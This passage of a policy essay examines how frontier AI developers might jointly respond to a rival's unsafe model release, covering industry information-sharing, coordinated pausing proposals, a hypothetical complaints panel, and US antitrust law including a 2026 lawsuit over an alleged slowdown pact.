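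If breaches are rare, most accusations can be false even when the accusers are fairly accurate. If 10 of every 100 releases are unsafe, and rivals condemn nine of those 10 but also 18 of the 90 safe ones, two-thirds of their accusations are false. Customers and officials who saw a few accusations prove false would reasonably start to ignore them all, including the true ones.

Permanent punishment makes mistakes even more harmful. If the group wrongly found a careful company in breach over 5 percent of its releases, the company would probably be permanently punished by its fourteenth release. Ostrom's small first penalties limit this damage. But a small penalty won't outweigh a large gain, so rivals could not rely on it to deter a breach that might be decisive or cause irreversible harm. In those cases, they would need a larger first response and stronger evidence before using it.

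Some responses would also cost the responders money, such as giving up revenue from the offender or delaying a shared project. Each of the four rivals could then save money by leaving the response to the other three, and would still benefit if they acted. If two of the four reason this way, nothing happens. In the models, traders solve this by punishing those who fail to punish, or by ending the arrangement if one trader fails to take part. Either would be a lot to ask of companies that have so far promised only to meet and develop standards.

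Rivals could reduce both problems by separating accusation from judgment. They know the technology and may be the first to notice that something is wrong, so they can supply useful evidence, but someone who gains nothing from the verdict should decide whether the evidence shows a breach. In the medieval model, a trader must also pay to bring a complaint, so a false one loses him money. Companies could similarly require an accuser to pay for any investigation that finds no breach.

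The judge's independence would be harder to copy. In the model, a judge who demands a bribe gains nothing and loses a fee, so he does better by staying honest. An evaluator of frontier AI could earn less by being honest, because it has only a handful of possible clients and, under the Accord, a company that dislikes a finding can hire another evaluator. Its independence would be safer if all the companies paid it a fixed contribution that none could withdraw after an unwelcome finding.

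## What would a joint response to an unsafe release consist of?

No published commitment by AI developers obliges them to respond together when one of them makes an unsafe release. In the White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments of 2024, each company made promises only about its own models. The Accord adds regular meetings, but its signatories did not agree to do anything about a member that breaks its commitments. A few other arrangements contain parts of a joint response, while some companies' own policies allow nearly the opposite.

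### What developers have agreed to do about one another

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry association for AI safety, runs the nearest thing to a joint warning system. In March 2025 all its members signed a voluntary agreement to share certain safety information (Frontier Model Forum, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). The participating companies are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed the Accord but does not participate, although in early 2026 the Forum planned to try sharing information with other frontier developers (Frontier Model Forum, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*).

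Members can warn one another about weaknesses in their models, people trying to steal or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. For example, if OpenAI found a prompt that defeated several companies' safeguards, it could tell the others before criminals discovered it.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses of information shared through the Forum, such as improving safeguards and preparing for incidents, but judging another member is not one of them. A company that learned through the Forum that a rival's model was dangerous could strengthen its own defences, but apparently could not use the information to accuse the rival. The full agreement is not public, as a commenter pointed out in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*,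 so outsiders do not know whether or how members enforce it.

The limit on use is sensible because a company would stop telling its rivals about its weaknesses if those rivals could use the information as evidence against it. The Frontier Model Forum warns that sharing quickly loses its value once participants fear penalties or competitive harm. Developers that want to accuse one another therefore need a separate channel.

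OpenAI made a much bolder promise about a rival in its 2018 Charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. The Charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. This "stop and assist" clause would end a race by having one developer drop out, but it doesn't cover a careless leader, and OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival qualifies.

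Companies' more recent clauses address careless rivals. One lets OpenAI relax its requirements after a rival's careless release, but only if doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm and OpenAI's own safeguards remain more protective than the rival's. Under a similar clause in Anthropic's October 2024 policy, if Anthropic lowered its safeguards because of a rival, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

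These clauses assume that if a dangerous model is already available, a second one adds less danger. But they can lead developers to weaken their safeguards. Suppose three developers each use ten safeguards, and one of them releases a model with only two. The second developer cuts its own to six, which is still more protective than the first. The third can then point to two less careful rivals and do the same. The first developer faces no penalty, and the other two have become less safe. In a joint response, the other two would keep their ten safeguards and press the first to restore the missing eight.

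Both kinds of response start with determining whether the rival released a model without adequate safeguards. Under the existing clauses, that decision is made by the company that would save money by relaxing its own rules. Developers could improve on this by agreeing not to use such a clause until someone independent has confirmed the rival's lapse.

### Pausing together

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, published an early detailed plan for joint action in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). It has five steps:

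1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
4. Researchers study the capability, and developers put safety measures in place.
5. Each developer resumes only when it meets agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the plan, which differ in what makes developers pause and in who can confirm that a model has failed.

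| Version | Why developers would pause | Who confirms the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Public pressure | They fear for their reputation | The developer, or an evaluator it lets in |
| A contract among developers | They agreed to pause under set conditions | The developer, unless the contract names someone else |
| A shared auditor | They agreed to pause if any member's model fails | The auditor |
| Law | They would break the law by continuing | A regulator, using the tests that the law requires |

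The plan gives developers less reason to hide dangerous capabilities they discover. A developer that stops to deal with such a capability normally falls behind, but it keeps its place if its rivals stop too.

But Alaga and Schuett designed the plan for a developer whose model fails a test. A developer that never ran the test has no failed result to report, so nothing triggers the pause. One solution would be to treat a missing result as a failed one. Under the first two versions, though, the plan would usually rely on the developer to report that it had skipped the test. The shared auditor would know, because the result would be missing from its files.

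A pause also works badly as a punishment. If four developers stop work because a fifth has released an untested model, and the fifth carries on, it gains customers at their expense. Pausing makes sense if the offender pauses too, or if the others need time to deal with a danger that their own models share.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to "support an international effort" to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed it, as did Dario Amodei. The signatories argued that no company or country can easily slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum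 grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if they cooperated.

The signatories wanted to be able to slow automated research, but did not yet ask anyone to do so. They also disagreed about how to slow it. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools for this should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman of the developer Thinking Machines wanted the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in.

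Amodei made a fuller proposal on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He was worried that AI had begun to help build its own successors, and that AI agents had attacked other companies' systems that summer. He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. They check whether it follows the practices it claims to follow, and they report incidents.
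2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

For the second step, Holland & Knight suggest that developers could agree on checkpoints. For example, a model that could break into computer systems at a certain rate would need particular safety certifications before its developer could release it or develop it further. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* divides the third step into four levels of difficulty. Governments would begin by banning a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. They could then agree to test models before release, limit how fast AI improves itself, and finally slow or pause development as a whole.

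Amodei's first two steps would provide precise duties and someone to notice a breach, but no promise by the other developers to act against a developer that breaks the limits. Amodei preferred regulation for that purpose because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily" (quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*). In June he had already argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a dangerous model, based on tests by a qualified third party.

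Three competitors endorsed the September essay within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators on similar terms. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

They had not all endorsed the same thing. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said research was unlikely to slow, but companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding releases would do little about dangerous models inside a company, but it is much easier to check than a research slowdown because everyone can see a release.

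The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares the difficulty of detecting breaches to a problem with the 1963 nuclear test ban. Governments banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, because they could not detect underground tests from a distance. Similarly, a data centre where an AI is training its own successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering questions about recipes. A promise about releases is therefore a better subject for a first joint response than a promise about the speed of research, even if research is the greater danger.

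Mark Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown. He wrote that every lab has "the responsibility and incentive" to move at a safe pace, and that Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months without asking others to go first (Associated Press, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). He did support independent evaluators (Business Standard, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). Jensen Huang of Nvidia has said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, 2026).

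Meta's delay shows that a company can hold back a product on its own. Anthropic has since also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. But both companies chose how long to wait, and neither was responding to a rival that had refused to delay. If Zuckerberg is right that each lab should answer only for itself, there is no place for a joint response. Meta is also one of the few companies whose participation in one would matter most.

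Trump dismissed the warnings. TheWrap quotes him as saying that "negative forces" were raising things that would not happen, and that "whoever wins with AI wins". Mike Johnson thought rushed regulation would lose the race to China. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, and said their calls would otherwise look like an attempt to capture the regulators. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a few powerful companies from one country would be setting limits for everyone. Others thought the plan too weak, including Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, who want to ban superintelligent AI.

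Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning their own body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It would set practical benchmarks for the companies' public safety commitments and might also test models itself (ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026)).

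The AI companies planning a standards authority have modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA can fine or expel a firm, and expulsion is devastating because the law generally requires brokers who deal with the public to be members. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies first wanted federal oversight of their body but now plan to go ahead without it. A developer expelled from that body could keep selling its models, because no law would require it to be a member.

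On 30 November Amodei published a second essay with principles for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* lists them, including government power to block unsafe models and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a powerful new model to build its successor. Amodei wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. Until Congress acts, any response to an unsafe release must come from existing law or from the companies.

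### An accusation with nobody to judge it

Suppose five imaginary developers, Alder, Birch, Cedar, Hazel and Rowan, have signed a non-binding commitment. Each promises to test whether a model can break into computer networks before releasing it, and to have an outside evaluator confirm that the test took place. They also promise to respond together to an unsafe release, but they have agreed on nothing else.

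On a Monday, Alder releases a model without publishing any test results. Birch's engineers try it on a copy of hospital software, and by Wednesday the model has found a way to break into the software. Birch concludes that Alder never tested the model.

Birch first has to give notice, but the commitment does not name anyone to receive it. Alder may not answer a private message. If Birch announces the problem publicly, customers may dismiss the accusation as advertising, and criminals will learn what the model can do. Birch decides to tell Alder and the other three developers in confidence.

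Birch's evidence shows that the model is dangerous, but not that Alder skipped the test. Alder may have run no test, run a poor one, or run a good one and ignored the result. It may also have run a good test, judged the risk acceptable and not yet published the report. Birch's experiment is consistent with all four possibilities, and the records that would show which one happened are on Alder's computers.

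Alder replies that it tested the model thoroughly, that the release is only a preview, and that a report will follow. It will not show its test records to competitors. That refusal might be an excuse, but an honest company could also refuse, because test records can reveal a good deal about how a model works.

The other three must now decide whom to believe. Rowan trusts Birch. Hazel wants to see the records first. Cedar published its own last report two months late and does not want to set a strict precedent. The process will probably stall here, with Birch and Rowan ready to act and Hazel and Cedar unwilling. If Alder earns $5 million a day from the model, it will earn $300 million during a 60-day dispute.

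Suppose Hazel changes its mind, so that three of the four are ready but still have no agreed response. Rowan wants to stop sharing safety warnings with Alder, which would make Alder's model less safe for the people already using it. Hazel wants everyone to pause new releases, which would send Alder more customers. Birch wants a public statement, which is the easiest option to agree on, but Alder can answer it with a statement of its own.

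The response also has no agreed end. After a month, Alder publishes a report. Hazel is satisfied, but Birch calls the test inadequate and continues the response alone. Customers see two competitors quarrelling, and Alder has little reason to do more because no particular step would restore its good standing.

### The same accusation before a standing panel

Now suppose that the five developers had also appointed a panel of independent experts to receive complaints and issue findings. They pay for it through fixed contributions, and nobody on it works for a developer or owns shares in one. The commitment defines a release as any access by the public, including a preview, so Alder cannot use the word "preview" to avoid the promise. The panel works to a timetable:

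| Day | What should happen | If Alder refuses to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Birch files a complaint, and the panel sends it to Alder | The timetable starts anyway |
| 5 | Alder gives the panel dated test records, which its evaluator confirms | The panel notes that Alder has not shown that it ran the test |
| 7 | Alder replies in writing | The panel goes ahead without a reply |
| 10 | The panel publishes its finding | Alder can criticize the finding but not block it |
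| 24 | Alder has run any missing test and fixed the problems it found | The other members begin the agreed response |
| After the repairs | The evaluator confirms them, and the panel restores Alder's good standing | The response continues, with a review every 30 days |

The panel asks whether Alder ran the promised test before the release and whether the evaluator confirmed it. It does not have to decide whether the model is safe, which experts might debate for months. If Alder had admitted permanent evaluators of the kind Amodei proposes, they could probably answer the panel's questions within a day. In practice, as thezvi complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, such evaluators do not yet have everything an employee has, partly because developers want to protect their intellectual property. But a dated record of one test reveals much less than a model's design, so Alder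 would have a weaker excuse for withholding the record.

The most important rule, which applies on day 5, is the developers' advance agreement that a company must be able to show it ran its tests, and that failing to do so is itself a breach. The panel has no subpoena power and cannot search Alder's computers, but this rule lets it make a finding without proving what happened inside the company. A false accusation would still take a few hours of Alder's staff time, but only the panel would see Alder's records, and an accuser whose complaint failed would pay for the investigation.

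The developers also have to decide whether a finding needs their approval. If all five had to agree, Alder could veto it. The World Trade Organization avoids this by adopting a panel's report unless every member objects, including the government that won. But since December 2019 a losing government has been able to block adoption by appealing, because the appellate body has no judges to hear the case. The United States refused to let members appoint new ones. The developers would be wise to let the panel's finding stand without a vote, and to name substitutes for any panellist who leaves.

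The panel therefore gets past the point where the first version stalled. By day 10, customers and officials know that Alder has not shown it tested its model. While the panel investigates, it can also ask Alder to restrict the model's hacking abilities, which a company can do quickly if customers use the model through its servers. Because the finding takes ten days instead of two months, Alder earns less from a breach before anyone responds, which makes the condition for deterrence easier to meet.

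The second version fails at the response stage because Alder can ignore the finding or leave the agreement. The developers could add a rule that nobody may leave while a complaint is pending, but that rule would also be non-binding, and a company willing to break one such promise may well break it too.

Some responses need no cooperation from Alder. The panel can publish a notice that the company is no longer in good standing, and the other members can send the finding to state attorneys general and the FTC. If Alder keeps telling hospitals that it follows the commitment, the finding gives a prosecutor good evidence that it is deceiving them. The members should keep sending Alder safety warnings, because withholding them would harm its users.

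These measures cost the other developers little, so they are more likely to carry them out, but the measures may not hurt a company with a very profitable model. Refusing to sell Alder computing power or to do business with its suppliers would hurt much more, but it would also cost the responders money and might be illegal for competitors to do together. A panel can recommend this, but it cannot make Cedar give up a profitable contract.

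Alder's return is simpler because the company knows from the first day what to do: run the test, fix any problems it finds and have the evaluator confirm both. The panel could also require the evaluator to confirm the tests for Alder's next two models before their release. If Alder objects, the dispute will at least be about a specific condition.

### A developer that never signed

If Alder had never signed the commitment, Birch could still notify it and the panel could still test the released model. But Alder would have no duty to reply or show its records. The panel could reasonably publish an opinion that the model is dangerous, though it could not find Alder in breach, because Alder would have made no promise.

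In this version, the response stalls at the evidence stage. The panel could publish its test and invite Alder to answer, and a large customer might refuse to buy the model until Alder did. The members could also ask a government to use whatever powers it has. But if established companies punished a newcomer for ignoring rules it never accepted, they would confirm the fears Gomez expressed. The panel should therefore use the same test for outsiders as for members, and let outsiders submit their results without joining.

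An outsider could also gain from the members' caution. The New Indian Express describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between two developers. In one outcome, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. In the model, this situation ends when the laggard becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not when it gets fewer chips. If that is right, showing Alder how dangerous its AI model is may do more good than trying to exclude it. Alder would have to believe the evidence, which is more likely if it comes from the panel than from a competitor.

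Alder's release could also trigger the clauses that allow other companies to relax their own safeguards. The members would need to agree beforehand that their promises still apply after an outsider's release, so that one non-signatory could not undo all of their commitments.

### A model that nobody can recall

Finally, suppose Alder did sign but released its model with open weights, so that anyone can download it and run it on their own computer. By the time Birch files its complaint on day 2, thousands of people may have copies. Alder can take down its download page, but it can't delete those copies, and users can remove the model's safeguards by training it further.

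The panel can still find a breach by day 10, which may deter the next one but comes too late to contain this model. The developers can respond to a hosted model after its release, but with open weights their most useful step has to come before release. They could require a developer to give the panel 30 days' notice before publishing any weights, along with the evaluator's confirmation that the tests are complete. The process would then stall only if a developer skipped the notice, and the panel could confirm that in minutes.

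Developers disagree about how dangerous such releases are. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic did not sign a July 2026 open letter on open weights. Three days after the letter appeared, Anthropic replied that it had never advocated a ban, while Amodei stressed that people could misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Birch and Alder do not have to settle that argument to follow the notice rule. Under the rule, Alder would run the same test it would run for any other model, but prove earlier that it had done so.

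If Alder publishes the weights anyway, the others should first try to protect people. Birch can tell the maker of the hospital software about the flaw, and all five can use their own models to find similar flaws and help fix them. Such help is much less useful against a model that makes it easier to build a biological weapon, because people's vulnerability to a pathogen can't be fixed with a software update.

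## Does competition law let rivals punish one another?

Alder's four rivals could hurt it badly by agreeing to cut off its computing power, but Alder could then sue them. Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, is meant to stop rivals from deciding among themselves what customers can buy and who may sell it. Rivals who jointly punish a company can end up deciding both, even if the company deserves it.

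The main American rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It covers much more than contracts, because judges look for a conscious commitment to a common plan. A nod can be enough, and so can a pledge binding in honour only. Even if a clause like the one in *Rose and Frank* stopped developers from suing one another over a broken promise, it would not stop an outsider from suing all of them for having made it.

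Some agreements are illegal in themselves, or "per se". If two airlines fix their fares, a court will not listen to evidence that the fares were reasonable. Judges assess most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs their effects on competition. The plaintiff has to show that the agreement harms competition, and the defendants can respond by showing that it also helps competition. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefits. The choice of method often decides the case, because plaintiffs usually lose under the rule of reason.

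Federal agencies, state attorneys general, customers and competitors can all sue. A private plaintiff who wins collects three times the loss. Any one defendant may have to pay the whole amount and, unlike a polluter under the Superfund law, cannot make the other defendants contribute.

### The dress designers' tribunal

The Supreme Court has already ruled on an industry that investigated, tried and punished people who broke its rules. In the 1930s the Fashion Originators' Guild of America brought together companies that designed women's clothes and companies that made the fabrics. Other manufacturers copied the designs and sold them cheaply, which was generally legal because copyright did not protect a dress. The guild called this "style piracy" and built a system to stop it:

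1. Members registered their designs with the guild.
2. About 12,000 shops agreed not to sell copies, many of them for fear of losing the members' clothes.
3. The guild's investigators visited shops to look for copies.
4. A guild tribunal decided whether a dress was a copy, and the shop could appeal.
5. If a shop would not cooperate, every member had to stop supplying it, and the guild could fine a member that carried on.

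This system had all five parts of an enforceable rule, and the Court condemned it in *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941). Justice Hugo Black wrote that the guild had in effect become an "extra-governmental agency" with its own courts, and had intruded on the power of Congress. The Court held that the FTC was right to refuse the guild's evidence that its boycott was a reasonable response to the harm from copying. Even if copying had been illegal, the members could not have joined together to punish it.

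A panel that hears complaints against AI developers would look a lot like the guild's tribunal, especially if every member had promised to boycott anyone the panel condemned. A court might care that the guild's tribunal belonged to the companies that profited from its verdicts, and that besides protecting designs, the guild restricted discounts and helped regulate the days on which shops could hold special sales. It might also care that the panel would be trying to stop unsafe models, which might kill people, rather than copied dresses. But the Court objected to private companies taking over the job of punishment, and that objection would still apply to a panel with a better cause.

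### Expulsion, standards and safety

Later decisions give industry bodies more room to discipline members. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), a purchasing cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops had expelled one of them, Pacific, without giving reasons or holding a hearing. Pacific could still buy from the cooperative's warehouse but lost its share of the profits. The Supreme Court held that the expulsion was not illegal per se unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something that shops needed to compete. The lack of a hearing did not determine whether the expulsion was legal.

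Expulsion is therefore fairly safe legally if membership is a convenience, but risky if a company can't compete without it. This makes sanctions hard to design, because the law most readily tolerates expulsion when it does the company least harm.

*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) shows how competitors can misuse a safety standard. A private association published an electrical code that many American governments adopted as law. At its annual meeting, the association was due to vote on a proposal to approve plastic conduit, the piping that protects wires in a building. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join and vote against it, and group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell them when to vote. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. A jury awarded a maker of plastic conduit $3.8 million, which the law tripled, and the Supreme Court let the verdict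 stand.

The Court still accepted that private standards can help competition if they rest on objective expert judgment and the procedure keeps companies with a financial interest from biasing the result. This is a good legal reason, in addition to the practical ones, to keep developers off a panel that judges their rivals.

Members may not be able to defend themselves by saying they acted for safety, because the Supreme Court rejected a similar defense in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). An association had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Congress had decided that competition is good for buyers, and judges could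 not make an exception for a trade that disagreed.

Safety can still matter under this decision. The engineers wanted to keep clients from comparing prices at all, whereas a published test result gives customers more to compare and leaves them free to buy the riskier product. A joint measure is much easier to defend if it informs customers than if it makes the choice for them. This reasoning fits AI less well in one respect, since a customer may knowingly choose a dangerous model because it is cheap and someone else will suffer the consequences. No court has yet had to decide the question, but Felstead thinks one might be more lenient with AI developers because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not buying anything.

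### Joint responses in order of risk

Alder's rivals have a choice of responses, and the American cases suggest roughly this order:

| Joint response | Legal risk | Reason | What would raise the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat information | Low | It helps each company protect its users and leaves each free to compete | Details of prices, release dates or plans |
| Publishing a finding | Low to moderate | It informs customers and takes no product away from them | Rivals who vote on the finding, or a test designed to fail one company |
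| Expulsion from a forum | Moderate | The other companies stop cooperating with Alder but do not stop it from selling | Membership that a company needs in order to compete |
| Refusing to deal with Alder | High | It is a boycott by competitors, as in the guild's case | Control over chips, computing power or large customers |
| Agreeing to delay releases | Highest | Competitors jointly limit what customers can buy | Fixed dates, checks on compliance and penalties |

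In a 2014 statement on cybersecurity, the US Department of Justice and the FTC said that companies that properly exchange technical data about attacks are unlikely to break antitrust law. A warning that a certain prompt defeats everyone's safeguards is much the same kind of data, unless it also mentions when the next model will come out.

Birch could also report Alder to a government. The Supreme Court has held since 1961 that competitors may jointly ask officials to act, even if they hope to damage a rival, unless the request is a sham. So the developers can join in urging a regulator to block Alder's model, but they can't safely agree to block it themselves.

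A company can legally refuse to deal with another if it makes that decision alone. Birch may stop buying from Alder whenever it likes, but it risks breaking competition law if it agrees with Cedar and Hazel that all three will stop, or if they persuade a supplier to join them. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), the maker of a gas burner alleged that an industry association had used tests that were not objective to deny its product a seal of approval, and that gas companies in the association then refused to supply gas for it. The Supreme Court allowed the suit to go ahead. A chipmaker that cut off Alder at the request of Alder's rivals would face similar legal questions.

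An agreement to delay releases comes last because it affects every participant's customers, not just Alder's. Courts treat a bare agreement to limit output much as they treat price-fixing. According to Holland & Knight, developers are in a weak position if they frame a joint project as an agreement to slow down together, and a much stronger one if they frame it as jointly funding safety research while each sets its own timetable.

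Felstead applies the same thinking to coordinated pausing, in which developers stop work when a model fails a test. If each developer pauses alone under public pressure, there is no agreement and little risk. A formal contract to pause could be illegal per se. An arrangement in which an auditor has a separate contract with each developer is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still holds back another company's product. The terms that make a pause work, such as notice, verification and consequences for cheating, are also a plaintiff's best evidence that the companies made an agreement.

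### Buist v. Anthropic

Customers have already sued over a slowdown. On 18 September 2026, six days after Dario Amodei's first essay on pacing, four people filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in northern California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the plaintiffs as AI users in Florida and California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent subscribers nationwide.

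The plaintiffs say that the four companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, so subscribers got less for their money. They want triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement. If a three-month delay reduced the value of 10 million subscriptions by $2 a month each, the loss would be $60 million and the award $180 million.

The plaintiffs' complaint contains no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. It relies on press reports and executives' public statements, and describes a deal "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. The plaintiffs allege that Amodei's essay was the offer and that the replies from Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis on the same day were the acceptance. They also cite the July statement by AI company employees, which mentioned the "intense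 competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

Much of this is weak evidence of an agreement. To survive an early motion to dismiss, plaintiffs need facts that make an agreement plausible, and it is hard to say what these companies agreed to. Amodei proposed that developers work out limits, but he did not set any that a rival could accept by posting a reply. People can publicly agree that an industry should slow down without promising one another to do it.

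The plaintiffs also stress Amodei's remark that some coordination would need a waiver. They say it proves that he knew the conduct was risky, and that Altman went ahead regardless. But Amodei may well have been waiting for a waiver before coordinating. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, quotes Altman's reply that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption "to begin the work of providing this confidence". Altman was talking about federal safety requirements and the public's confidence, and did not say that OpenAI would slow down.

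The most damaging fact for the defendants is that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, as its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed. Those talks were probably lawful if they concerned outside evaluators or common tests, but the plaintiffs' case is much stronger if the companies discussed how fast to train their next models. The companies' internal messages would show which it was, but the plaintiffs can normally demand them only if the case survives the early motions.

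Even if subscribers proved there was an agreement, they would have to show that it harmed them. They accept that each company may slow down on its own. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that they do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, which the law protects anyway. They would therefore need to identify a model or feature that was delayed by the agreement rather than by its developer's own concerns.

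The main dispute so far has been over procedure. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reports that SpaceXAI tried to leave the case and take its part to arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in late October. On 16 November, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported that the judge had refused to let the company separate itself. No court has decided whether the four companies made an agreement, or whether any such agreement was illegal.

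The suit looks weak on the public evidence, but it may still discourage cooperation. Felstead points out that a company's lawyers must consider years of litigation, class actions and state attorneys general who need not follow federal policy. A developer deciding whether to join a response against Alder would have the same worries. Alder would also be a better plaintiff than a subscriber because it could point to its lost sales.

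### Do developers need a waiver?

Amodei wanted the government to mediate between the companies, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). Companies later seem to have asked for more. In *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, Koenig (2026) reported on 7 October that they had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

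Current and former officials were unenthusiastic about an antitrust exemption, according to statements collected by Mondaq, a website that republishes articles by law firms. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large companies would use the two together to keep out newcomers. Lina Khan, who led the FTC under Biden, thought existing laws could already deal with dangerous products. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, also considered existing law sufficient, but offered to meet any developer with a concrete concern. Jonathan Kanter, his predecessor under Biden, said that genuine safety work needs no exemption because antitrust law does not forbid it.

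They are right about most of what developers have said they want to do. Companies can admit evaluators, fix one another's security holes and fund research without a waiver. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, likewise finds more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. But Kanter's answer doesn't help a company that wants to agree with its rivals on how fast to advance, as Amodei's second step would involve, or to boycott a rival that goes too fast. The law may well forbid both the agreement and the boycott, however sincere the motive. Companies could also face private suits that the FTC's chairman would not have brought.

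In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published answers from antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption, and many would welcome guidance. One recalled that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited the engineers' case and objected to letting agencies weigh competition against other benefits at all, because judges would then have to consider every worthy cause. A third thought the government should regulate the major developers in advance because they had already shown that their incentives do not lead them to protect the public.

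Felstead also opposes a general exemption. He wants the agencies to say when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason, a standard that would at least let companies argue that the pause does more good than harm. He thinks the cleanest solution would be for Congress to require developers to stop when a model crosses a set threshold, since a company that obeys a statute is not conspiring with anyone. But he considers this the least likely outcome in the near term. In an earlier paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), he suggested building on laws that already protect information sharing and joint research.

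The agencies have less guidance in force now than two years ago. In December 2024 they withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000. They were working on a replacement by July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In September, Woodward said the Justice Department was considering guidance on AI safety. Neither document had appeared by early December.

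### The carmakers' tanks

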